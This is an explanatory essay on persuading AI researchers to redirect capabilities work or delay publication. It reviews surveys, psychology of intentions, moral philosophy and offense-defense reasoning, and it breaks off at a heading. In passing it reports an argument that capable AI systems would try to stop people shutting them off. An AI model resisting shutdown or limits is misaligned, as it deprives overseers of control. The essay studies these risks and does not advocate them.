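# How to persuade AI researchers to change research agendas or withhold publication

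## Why researchers who agree that AI is risky rarely change their work

Many capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems began as results that one researcher or a small team chose to pursue and publish. Some scientists believe that some of this work raises the chance of serious harm, from cheap cyberattacks to the loss of human control over very capable systems, and they have tried to persuade colleagues to change topics or withhold results. Others answer that open publication lets more people find faults, and that faster progress in AI will bring large benefits. Many researchers agree that the danger is real but continue the same work.

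A researcher urged to change their work because of AI risk has to decide either what to study or what to publish. The first decision, which sets their research agenda for the coming months or years, comes up when a doctoral student picks a thesis topic or a professor writes a grant application. The second comes up once they have a result, which they can release in full, release in part, delay, or keep private. Publishing is harder to undo than changing topics, because a researcher can return to a topic after a year away but can't recall a method that others have read. Disputes over both decisions mostly concern capabilities research, whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply.

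"Advanced AI could cause human extinction" is a general risk claim, meaning that it describes a grave harm AI may cause but leaves open what any one person should do about it. A decision-specific case is an argument that a named researcher should choose a particular option in a named decision. For example, if Maria has found a way to train language models with half the usual computing power, a decision-specific case might be that she should hold back her code for six months because no other group is close to the same method and the people who build safeguards can use the time. Someone can accept that AI could cause extinction and still reject this case, for instance because three other groups are about to post the same method.

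### How results spread, and who decides

AI results spread quickly, and mostly no one has to approve them first. Researchers post preprints, papers that no journal or conference has yet reviewed, on public servers such as arXiv, often with the code. Some also release the model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, which let anyone who downloads them run and modify the system. Peer review happens at large conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, often after the preprint has circulated for months. Many people publish this way. To find survey participants for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 AI-related papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers had 165,226 different authors.

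At a university, the people doing the research usually have a large say in what they study and when they publish. A professor sets a lab's agenda within what funders will pay for, doctoral students agree on their topics with a supervisor, and co-authors decide together when to post a paper. At a company, managers set the agenda, and a researcher typically needs the employer's approval to release a paper or model. An appeal to a professor can therefore reach the person who decides, whereas a company researcher can object, ask for a transfer or resign, but often can't make the decision alone.

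### What researchers did after hearing the arguments

The most direct evidence on belief and action comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates drew 92 of them from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked in academia. The interviews focused on two arguments. The first is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second is that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. Fifty-five of the 97 researchers said at some point that the first argument was valid, though some of them also called it invalid at another point.

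Five to six months later, Gates contacted the interviewees again, and 95% responded. Of those who answered the follow-up questions, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% reported that it had led them to take a new action at work. The share who dropped a topic or withheld a paper can be no higher than 15%, because "new action at work" also includes much smaller steps.

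These numbers are self-reported, and the researchers could easily guess which answers the people running the project hoped for. Gates had no control group, so some of the 15% might have taken the same step without the interview. The conversations also predate the systems that researchers now use every day. The interviewer's standard introduction cited GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as an example of recent progress, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. People who have since watched AI agents write most of a company's code may respond differently, in either direction. The gap between the two figures is more reliable than the figures themselves, because the same people answered both questions at the same time. A wish to please would have to inflate the answers about belief much more than the answers about action to produce a gap of that size.

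Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would be interested in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, but almost all of those said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or better incentives. This share probably overstates interest in the whole group, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments. The researchers heard general claims about risk and, at most, a broad invitation to join another field, and nobody was asked to abandon a particular project or delay a particular paper. The 15% therefore measures the effect of general claims on people who had almost nothing to decide, and a case for a specific decision might do better or worse.

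In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations he had during his master's degree and doctorate, mostly with doctoral students. This is a generous total that includes short chats, talks and poster sessions. Most people were more open to the concerns than he had expected. Yet even those who agreed that the problem was very large, and knew how they could contribute, "rarely change their actions". Many preferred to redescribe their existing topic so that it sounded more like AI safety. A count of changed agendas could therefore wrongly include old work with a new introduction.

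In a later comment on the same essay, Hobbhahn estimated that "probably still less than 1 in 10" people meaningfully change their actions. By then he had spoken mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, as he acknowledged, so the estimate may have little to do with academics. He kept no systematic record in either period. His impressions are still some evidence because they agree with Gates's figures, even though the interviewer and country were different and the format was looser.

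Seniority may widen the gap between agreeing that AI is risky and changing one's work. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares machine-learning researchers by career stage, using data that the research group AI Impacts collected in 2022. Those with five years of experience or less rated the risks of very capable AI higher than their seniors did. Hobbhahn likewise found postdoctoral researchers and professors the most dismissive, although he had talked to only a handful of professors. If the pattern holds, the researchers most likely to agree need approval for their topics from supervisors, who are the least likely to agree. Because the comparison relies on survey answers, it cannot show whether experience itself makes researchers less worried.

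### Where researchers' opinions stand

Surveys make it unlikely that researchers as a whole fail to act simply because they think the risk is negligible. The largest recurring survey is by AI Impacts, which questioned authors in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

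AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Among the 1,489 people who answered any of three wordings of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061; by the end of 2024, that date had moved up to 2042.

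The same respondents were divided on whether to slow down. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Far more, 72%, wanted more or much more research on AI safety, which is easy to favour for someone who works on something else. A researcher can consistently believe that catastrophe has a 10% chance and that faster progress is better, for instance because they expect very large benefits in the other 90% of cases, or because they think a slowdown would give less careful developers the lead. An argument that only raises their estimate of the risk does not address either reason.

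Portfolio notes that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, whose answers matter most, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its addresses. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the security incidents and training pauses of summer 2026. Probabilities for an unprecedented event are also judgements that nobody can check against past frequencies.

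O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London object to asking researchers for such probabilities. They argue that asking for them treats respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher had earlier attributed doubts about the survey's robustness to misunderstandings of the method, perhaps partly because the write-up of the 2022 round was terse. The London group instead asked respondents to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 4,260 people responded, a response rate of 7.6%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Asked about the overall balance, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweigh or match the risks.

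The two surveys are easier to reconcile than the dispute over method suggests. A researcher asked directly about extinction can give it a one-in-ten chance and still think first of faked videos when asked for their greatest worry. The 3% figure is probably more useful to anyone hoping to change a research agenda, because it better reflects what researchers think about when no one has raised extinction.

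Two thirds of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. But nearly a quarter of the worries that respondents described in their own words concerned what users do with AI, and the survey team sees some evidence that researchers hold scientists responsible for the research and society responsible for its uses. A researcher who thinks this way can worry a great deal about misuse without seeing a reason to change topic. The belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable can evidently lead to both concern about AI and support for building it quickly. The survey left AGI undefined, but the term usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to worry about existential risk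 or alignment (5% against 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Newer polls are small. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, though they disagreed about when it would arrive and how to govern it. The trade publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, and that 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity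 within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping development.

These figures do not establish a shift from the 34% who chose a slower pace in December 2024, because the questions differ and a sample of 103 volunteers is weak evidence. Opinions also still vary widely. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control was before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to estimate.

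AI company employees with similar fears have made opposite decisions about whether to stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, echoed the warning and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, but stayed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The nonprofit Palisade Research has since published online interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced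 the risk. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, according to a Czech account of the series, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Palisade recruited through its own contacts and ended up with many members of safety teams, so the interviews can't show how common each choice is. They do show what the disagreement is about. Nanda stays because of what he believes his own work does, so a colleague who wanted him to resign would have to dispute that belief. Quoting a higher probability of extinction would not help, and might give him a stronger reason to stay.

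### From intention to behaviour

Even a researcher who has decided to change course may not do it. Psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap and have measured it for decades, mostly for behaviours such as exercise, diet and medical screening. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), a review of that work, concluded that people carry out their intentions about half the time.

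The same two psychologists' earlier meta-analysis, from 2006, gives a better idea of how much persuasion can change behaviour. Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in which an intervention had strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group. They reported the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Intentions rose by 0.66 on this scale and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

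Researchers can agree that AI is risky without intending to do anything about it. Gates's figures allow a rough estimate of how common this is among the 51% whose beliefs changed. If 15% of the whole group acted, and people carry out half of their intentions, then about 30% had formed an intention. That leaves about a fifth of the group who changed their beliefs but had no plan to act. The one-half comes from other people and other behaviours, so the split is only an illustration. But it suggests that some researchers never form an intention while others form one and don't carry it out, and that reminders and encouragement can help only the second group.

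For people who do intend to act, the best-studied aid is an if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention. The person decides in advance how to respond to a specific situation, such as "If the experiments confirm the speed-up, then I will send the draft to two outside reviewers before I post it." *The When and How of Planning* (2024), by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Peter Gollwitzer, gathered 642 tests of these plans. Effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across different kinds of outcome, which means the average person with a plan does better than about 61% to 75% of people without one. The plans worked better when people used the explicit if-then form, rehearsed it, and were already strongly motivated to reach the goal. Few of these tests resemble a decision to give up a line of research, which takes months and involves supervisors, co-authors and employers. If-then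 plans are better suited to decisions about publication, because finishing a draft is a definite moment when a researcher can choose what to do.

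## The claims that lead from a general risk to one decision

Between "AI could cause a catastrophe" and "Maria should keep her code private for six months" lie several further claims. Someone who wants a researcher to change course has to defend all of them, and it helps to write them down separately as premises:

1. The researcher has these options, and the list leaves out no better one.
2. The work contributes to a stated harm by a stated route.
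3. It contributes more than a negligible amount, even after one allows for what other people would do anyway.
4. The harm outweighs the benefits of going ahead.
5. Another option on the list does better.
6. That option costs the researcher no more than others can reasonably ask.
7. Waiting for more evidence is worse than deciding now.

If all seven premises are true, the researcher should take the better option now. A belief that AI could be catastrophic does not settle any of them. Suppose Maria, whose method halves the computing power needed to train a language model, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at one in five. She can keep that estimate and still doubt each premise.

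A researcher may be unable to keep her code private. A co-author may already have shared it, or her grant may require her to release it within a year. Reading the grant and asking her co-authors would settle this. If she can't keep the code private, asking her to do so will fail, however dangerous the code is. People may also overlook some of her options. Even if publishing everything is worse than publishing nothing, publishing the paper without the code might be better than both.

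Some options need other people's cooperation. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes two people who each choose between two acts. The best outcome follows if both choose the second act, the next best if both choose the first, and a mismatch is bad. If both have chosen the first, neither can improve the outcome alone. Parfit argues that they may still have failed to do what they ought, because each should have asked whether they could persuade the other to switch too. Two labs may be in the same position if each rushes to publish because it expects the other to, so Maria's list should include calling the other lab.

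The route is the series of steps by which the work could lead to harm. In Maria's case, companies might adopt her method, train a more capable model for the same money, and develop systems capable of serious cyberattacks some months earlier, before defenders have repaired the most exposed software. Evidence could come from how quickly companies adopted similar methods in the past, and from what defenders would do with the extra months. Without these steps, the argument applies equally to every paper in the field.

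Calling a project "capabilities research" does not show how it would add to the risk, because work under that label varies a great deal. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours judged that training larger models on more data speeds up the arrival of very powerful AI the most, that better algorithms and data may also matter substantially, and that fine-tuning and applications matter less. It last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, just before companies began to get large gains from reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, so the low ranking of later stages is probably out of date. 80,000 Hours also notes that slower progress now could mean faster progress later, because the world's stock of computing power would keep growing. Someone who says that Maria's paper would bring very powerful AI three months closer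 therefore has to explain why those three months are worth more now than later.

Maria could accept the route and still think her paper changes almost nothing, because other groups are about to post the same method. Evidence for this includes what those groups are working on and how soon they could rediscover the result. If her contribution is negligible, withholding the code won't reduce the harm, although she may have other reasons to withhold it.

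A small probability does not by itself make a contribution negligible. Parfit grants that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but he denies that it is irrational for a nuclear engineer to think about the same chance of killing a million. If many reactors each contain many parts with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. The relevant measure is expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. But the same reasoning applies to a tiny chance that Maria's paper helps someone prevent a catastrophe, so small probabilities don't automatically favour secrecy.

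Her method would also let university groups, including some that study safety, train models they can't afford today. Supporting the fourth premise means comparing the total benefits and losses of publishing with those of withholding. Her work can do real harm and still be worth publishing if the benefits are larger. A one-in-five chance of extinction doesn't settle this comparison, because it is an estimate for AI as a whole, not for the difference her code makes.

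Even if publishing in full does more harm than good, a particular alternative may be no better. A six-month delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare, and sending the code privately to safety researchers helps only if none of them leaks it. Changing Maria's agenda may not help either, since she may be excellent at making training cheaper and mediocre at the topic someone urges her to take up. Persuading her therefore takes evidence that a specific alternative would be better, as well as evidence that her present plan is harmful.

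If Maria is a doctoral student whose thesis rests on this paper, she could lose the degree or a job if it is delayed for long. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) finds it plausible that no one can be obliged to make too great a personal sacrifice, but says that this would not change which career does most good. Similarly, if holding the paper back would be too great a sacrifice for Maria, it could still be best for the world, but a persuader could say only that it would be admirable, not that she ought to do it. A persuader can ask her what she would lose, and can sometimes reduce the loss.

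Finally, she may agree with all of this but want to learn more before deciding. For a publication, waiting usually means keeping the code private a little longer, so someone who asks for a short delay needs to prove very little about timing. Someone who asks her to delete the code or leave the field for good needs to show that further evidence would arrive too late or be unlikely to change the answer. Otherwise the argument supports only a pause while she investigates. For a research agenda, waiting means continuing the work, and a student who waits a year may be too far into a thesis to change it.

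### "If I don't, someone else will"

A standard objection to the premise about contribution is that if one researcher refuses, another will do the same work. This is partly a factual claim, and it can be mistaken. MacAskill illustrates the basic calculation with Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would save nine, Sophie adds only one. The same calculation applies to harm. If an engineer speeds up a dangerous project by ten days, and the next candidate would have sped it up by nine, the engineer's taking the job brings the project forward by one day.

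However, this subtraction leaves out what the replacement would do instead. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis on replaceability, Todd (2012) points out that if Sophie takes the job, the next candidate takes a different one, which displaces a third person, and so on down a chain. Similarly, if an AI company hires Maria, another engineer may join a rival. MacAskill and Todd both helped to found 80,000 Hours, which later played down the replaceability argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it said that nobody can be confident that replaceability makes their impact small without a much more detailed analysis, such as the one it had done for doctors. Its guide to AI companies adds that a job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, and that high salaries and fast hiring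 suggest a shortage of talent. If there is a shortage, an extra applicant would increase the total amount of work done.

These corrections matter more for jobs than for publications. Two engineers can do more than one, but a second copy of Maria's method adds little once the first is public. The objection is therefore true in some cases. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers what follows when it is. His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover remarks that a hired killer or a gas-chamber guard could say the same. He still thinks that consequences should decide, so he can't reject the argument just because it would excuse terrible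 acts.

Glover begins with the weaker claim that one person's act makes only a tiny difference. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. The villagers lose as much as before, but no bandit takes enough from anyone for the victim to notice. Glover concludes that when a harm comes in degrees, each act counts for its fraction of the total, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If a hundred papers of equal weight together bring a dangerous system forward by a hundred days, each paper accounts for one day, even if nobody can detect it.

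This rule does not help against the stronger claim that one person's act makes no difference, because the hundred days pass just as quickly if another group posts Maria's method. Parfit shows why dividing credit goes wrong in such cases. Saving a hundred trapped miners takes four people standing on a platform, and four are ready to do it. A fifth person could join them or save ten people elsewhere. If each of the five gets credit for twenty lives, the fifth should join, and the ten people elsewhere die needlessly. Blaming Maria for one hundredth of a speed-up she could not have prevented repeats this mistake.

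Glover's own answer to the weapons scientist is to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for useful work, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. A refusal on principle also affects colleagues in a way that an unsuccessful application does not, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Refusals sometimes encourage further refusals, in what he calls a spiral, although he admits that it is often impossible to predict where one will begin. For an AI researcher with many students and followers, these effects could easily exceed the direct effect of one paper.

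Side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing a job. Glover imagines a scientist with little standing among colleagues, a large family to support, and almost no chance of another job. Side effects might then favour taking the weapons job, and he accepts that conclusion. Someone who wants to persuade an obscure doctoral student in the same position therefore needs either better evidence that the student's choice would make a difference or an argument that doesn't depend on its making one.

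### Complicity, fairness, duty and consent

One such argument is that people should not take part in wrongdoing, whatever others do. Glover calls a version of it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. His main objection is that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers who are about to shoot twenty prisoners tell a traveller that if he shoots one, the others will go free. Glover thinks that a traveller who refuses in order to protect his integrity gives his own character too much weight.

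But the objection holds only if refusing makes things worse. If a rival will publish Maria's method anyway, her refusal causes no deaths, and her wish to stay out of it needs much less justification. 80,000 Hours agrees that there is a strong common-sense case for not doing harmful work oneself, even if it would happen anyway. The complicity argument is weakest when staying involved would let her reduce the harm, which is what people who do safety work at AI companies say they are doing.

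Parfit explains complicity without appealing to integrity. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, yet it would be absurd to say that neither person acted wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He limits this set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, since otherwise it would include people who had nothing to do with the harm. If Maria and one rival publish the same dangerous method on the same day, both belong to the group, and neither can excuse publishing it on the grounds that the other did too.

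The case is less clear when the substitute never acts. If Maria takes a job and the next candidate goes home, they have not acted together. Parfit's principle also applies only where the acts are harmful overall, so it can't replace the comparison of harms and benefits. Consequentialists also disagree about whether to accept the principle. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses the dispute, in which Frank Jackson defended judging acts by their individual effects and Ben Eggleston published a reply.

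Fairness gives a reason to hold back when others are already doing so. Glover discusses David Lyons's example of eight people who offer to push a car uphill when six would be enough. Anyone who stops pushing makes it harder for the rest. Glover thinks voting is different because one person's failure to vote does not make voting more tiring for anyone else. The teaching notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) object that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong to leave the work to others even if this does not add to their burden.

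Suppose five labs have agreed to keep a class of results private and Maria's lab publishes one. Her lab gains citations because the others held back, and it makes their promise harder to keep, so either view of fairness counts against publishing. If no one else is holding back, she has little obligation to do so under either view. Parfit makes a similar point with a thousand people who each have a pint of water and a thousand wounded men who are intensely thirsty. If one pint is shared among all the men, each gets a thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. Parfit argues that everyone should still contribute if enough others do. A persuader can therefore strengthen an appeal to fairness by showing Maria who else has agreed. If nobody has, each lab can promise to hold back if the others do, although Parfit warns that large groups rarely reach unanimity.

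Professional duty doesn't depend on what others do. A structural engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can't excuse it by saying that a colleague would have signed. The philosopher John Forge, who argues that weapons research is morally wrong, agrees with Mario Bunge that people who design technologies must accept moral responsibility for the effects of their work. Two thirds of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues said something similar about people who create AI systems. But Maria could accept responsibility for the effects of her work and still not know what to do about them. Forge objects to work whose purpose is to help people kill, whereas a cheaper training method has many uses. This kind of duty is a better reason to test the method, warn users and ask for outside review than to abandon the subject.

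According to the argument from consent, AI developers are like a chemist who runs a dangerous experiment in a block of flats without asking the neighbours. Even if the experiment will probably succeed and the results would benefit everyone, the neighbours can object that the chemist had no right to take that risk for them. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, and works to bring it closer, exposes billions of people to a risk they never accepted.

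A reply can be drawn from MacAskill's example of an engineer who takes a job at a petrochemical company to donate her salary. Her employer harms people by emitting carbon dioxide, but if she emits no more than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job. On this view, Maria does not impose a risk on anyone who would have faced it anyway. MacAskill thinks the moral reasons against jobs such as hit man or concentration-camp guard are much stronger, and he does not extend the argument to them. He was not writing about AI, and a researcher who believes in a one-in-five chance of extinction might reasonably wonder whether capabilities work is more like the engineer's job or the guard's.

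The argument from consent also has a wider problem, because people impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, and nobody consented to a delay in new medicines either. The argument works best if the risk is very large and a public body could decide for the people who bear it. In that case, it gives Maria more reason to submit her result to outside review than to decide alone that nobody should have it.

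### The dispute over capabilities work

In *Request* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from very capable AI, asked everyone who advances AI capabilities for its own sake to stop. He thinks building artificial general intelligence eventually is imperative, so he did not ask for a permanent halt, but he expects everyone to die if people build it before they understand what they are doing. As an alternative, he suggested studying how modern AI systems work, preferably in a group whose members promise not to use their findings to advance capabilities until they understand the systems much better.

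Soares thus names a harm, an alternative and a limit on how long researchers would have to hold back. He says that capabilities work contributes significantly to the danger, but he doesn't estimate how much any one researcher adds or discuss what they would lose by stopping. One reader of the post was looking for a job in AI safety but thought such jobs were hard to get, especially outside the United States, and was unsure of finding one. That person would need a salary as well as a request to stop. Other readers objected that China would continue anyway, and that holding AI back would prolong suffering that it could end.

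The request exempts people whose alignment research advances capabilities as an unwanted side effect. Some readers thought this would give almost anyone an excuse to continue. Soares acknowledged that some would use it that way, but replied that many people advance capabilities directly and on purpose, and that it is worth asking them to stop. Readers also disagreed about how often safety work has this side effect. One pointed to Hyena Hierarchy, a paper that cites research on how models work internally and proposes a design that might let models handle much longer texts. Another answered that researchers can test for the problem by measuring general ability and safety separately, and that some kinds of safety research don't increase general ability. The test is useful, but it can't detect whether somebody else will later build on an idea to advance capabilities.

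Opponents of working at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, make a similar argument about jobs. 80,000 Hours accepts much of it. Most roles there, including those in marketing and product design, probably help speed up development, leaving less time to reduce the risks. Staff may come to take the dangers less seriously because their colleagues do, and high pay makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Other critics extend the argument to safety teams. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model towards the answers they prefer, began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also helped make chatbots a commercial success.

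One of the three strongest replies is that employees can influence a company from inside by raising complaints, refusing tasks or alerting the public. Critics answer that senior staff get the most sensitive information, that a whistleblower can usually speak out only once, and that there may never be one clear moment to do so. 80,000 Hours thinks such action often makes no difference, and advises against taking a job mainly for the influence. This reply is probably the weakest of the three for a junior engineer.

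Safety work that needs frontier models gives a better reason to join. Employees may be able to study stronger systems than outsiders can, with more computing power and more experienced colleagues. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall even when it also speeds up the field, though it calls the question very controversial. Neel Nanda, for example, stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his own work directly reduces the risk. To test this argument, someone in his position would have to name the project, explain why it needs inside access, and ask whether the company also uses the results to make its models more capable. The argument does not apply to a colleague whose job is to train larger models.

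That colleague needs the third reply, that careful developers should stay ahead of careless ones. If only the people who worry about risk resign, the work passes to people who don't worry about it. A company in the lead can also set an example. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which ties safety commitments to a model's capabilities, influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics reply that people worried about AI risk helped start all three companies, and that each new company added a competitor to the race.

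What later happened to the same policy supports the critics. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A commitment with that exception offers the least protection when the race is closest. The company may still be more careful than its rivals, but anyone who relies on the argument needs evidence that their employer would give up some of its lead for safety.

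A person can also combine these replies by saying, "Someone else would do the capabilities work just as well, but nobody else would care as much about safety." This deserves suspicion because it requires the speaker to be easy to replace in one part of the job and hard to replace in the other. Both can be true of someone with unusual safety skills and ordinary engineering ability. But laboratories hire selectively, and a candidate who beats hundreds of others for an engineering post is unlikely to be an ordinary engineer.

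## Estimating what a piece of research would change

How much harm Maria's paper would do depends on the difference between two futures, one in which she publishes her training method and one in which she doesn't. This difference is the paper's counterfactual effect. Nobody can observe it directly, because only one of the futures will happen, but she can estimate it by answering five questions in order:

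1. Who would use the result, and what would they do with it?
2. Do these people already have it? If not, could they apply it, and is it the only thing they lack?
3. What would people who defend against the harm gain from it, and how fast could they act?
4. How long would others take to find it if she kept it private?
5. What would the world lose while it stayed private?

Suppose a researcher has found a way to halve the price of training a model. If every group that might do harm with her method already has something as good, she can publish without estimating anything else. Her likely users include the companies that train the largest models, smaller AI firms, university groups, government hacking teams, and security companies that look for flaws in software. These groups would do very different things with cheaper training, so a single estimate for the whole field would be of little use.

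### Attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers, who want to misuse a technology, more than defenders, who want to prevent misuse.

Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. To benefit, they also have to find the paper, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Maria's method halves the cost of training a model, but this doesn't help a criminal gang that still can't afford to train one. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too, for example by learning from a detector's design what to evade.

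The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the Goldilocks zone, and it differs for each part of a release. A new idea is most valuable to strong groups that almost came up with it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones can rewrite it from the paper. Trained weights matter most to groups that can't pay for the training. In Maria's case, the groups in the zone are probably smaller AI firms and well-funded government teams.

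Defenders may also have the knowledge already. If they don't, publication helps them only if it brings more people to work on the problem, a good solution exists, and they can get that solution to everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often fix one within weeks, and computers install the fix automatically. But in 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. If scientists had published uranium-enrichment methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan could have built bombs sooner, but those methods would not have helped either country build better bunkers.

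Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the locks than to the software, because many AI attacks exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Automatic detection is less helpful than it might seem. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that once a detector had filtered out some of its articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The defenders may also be large technology companies whose many AI researchers would have had the same insight without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

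They argued from a handful of examples, mostly fake text and fake voices, and did not count papers, so this is not a measured rate. Maria is worried about cyberattacks, which do exploit software, so their reasoning leaves more room for defence in her case. Security companies could use her method to train better flaw-finding models. But attackers could use a new model on the day they finished training it, while a hospital with old equipment might take a year to install a fix. On these assumptions, publishing probably helps attackers more at first and defenders more later, and how soon that shift comes depends on how quickly organisations repair their systems.

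The framework covers only deliberate misuse, though Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending it to accidents by replacing the attackers with people who use a technology carelessly. Maria needs this extension because the companies most likely to adopt her method mean no harm. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend assessing the line of research a paper belongs to, since a harmless first version may become dangerous once others improve it. When OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, critics of the decision argued that the model's output was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but other researchers soon began to solve that problem.

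Shevlane and Dafoe think Maria should ignore the chance that another research group will soon publish the same method, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This rule stops ten groups from each publishing on the grounds that the other nine would, and it suits a conference or a group of labs choosing a common policy. But if Maria is deciding alone and nobody will follow her example, the rule would lead her to overestimate what withholding the method would achieve. She can estimate the effect of withholding it alone and the effect of every group doing so. If only the second is large, whoever is trying to persuade her should also talk to the other groups.

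### A questionnaire about catastrophic risk

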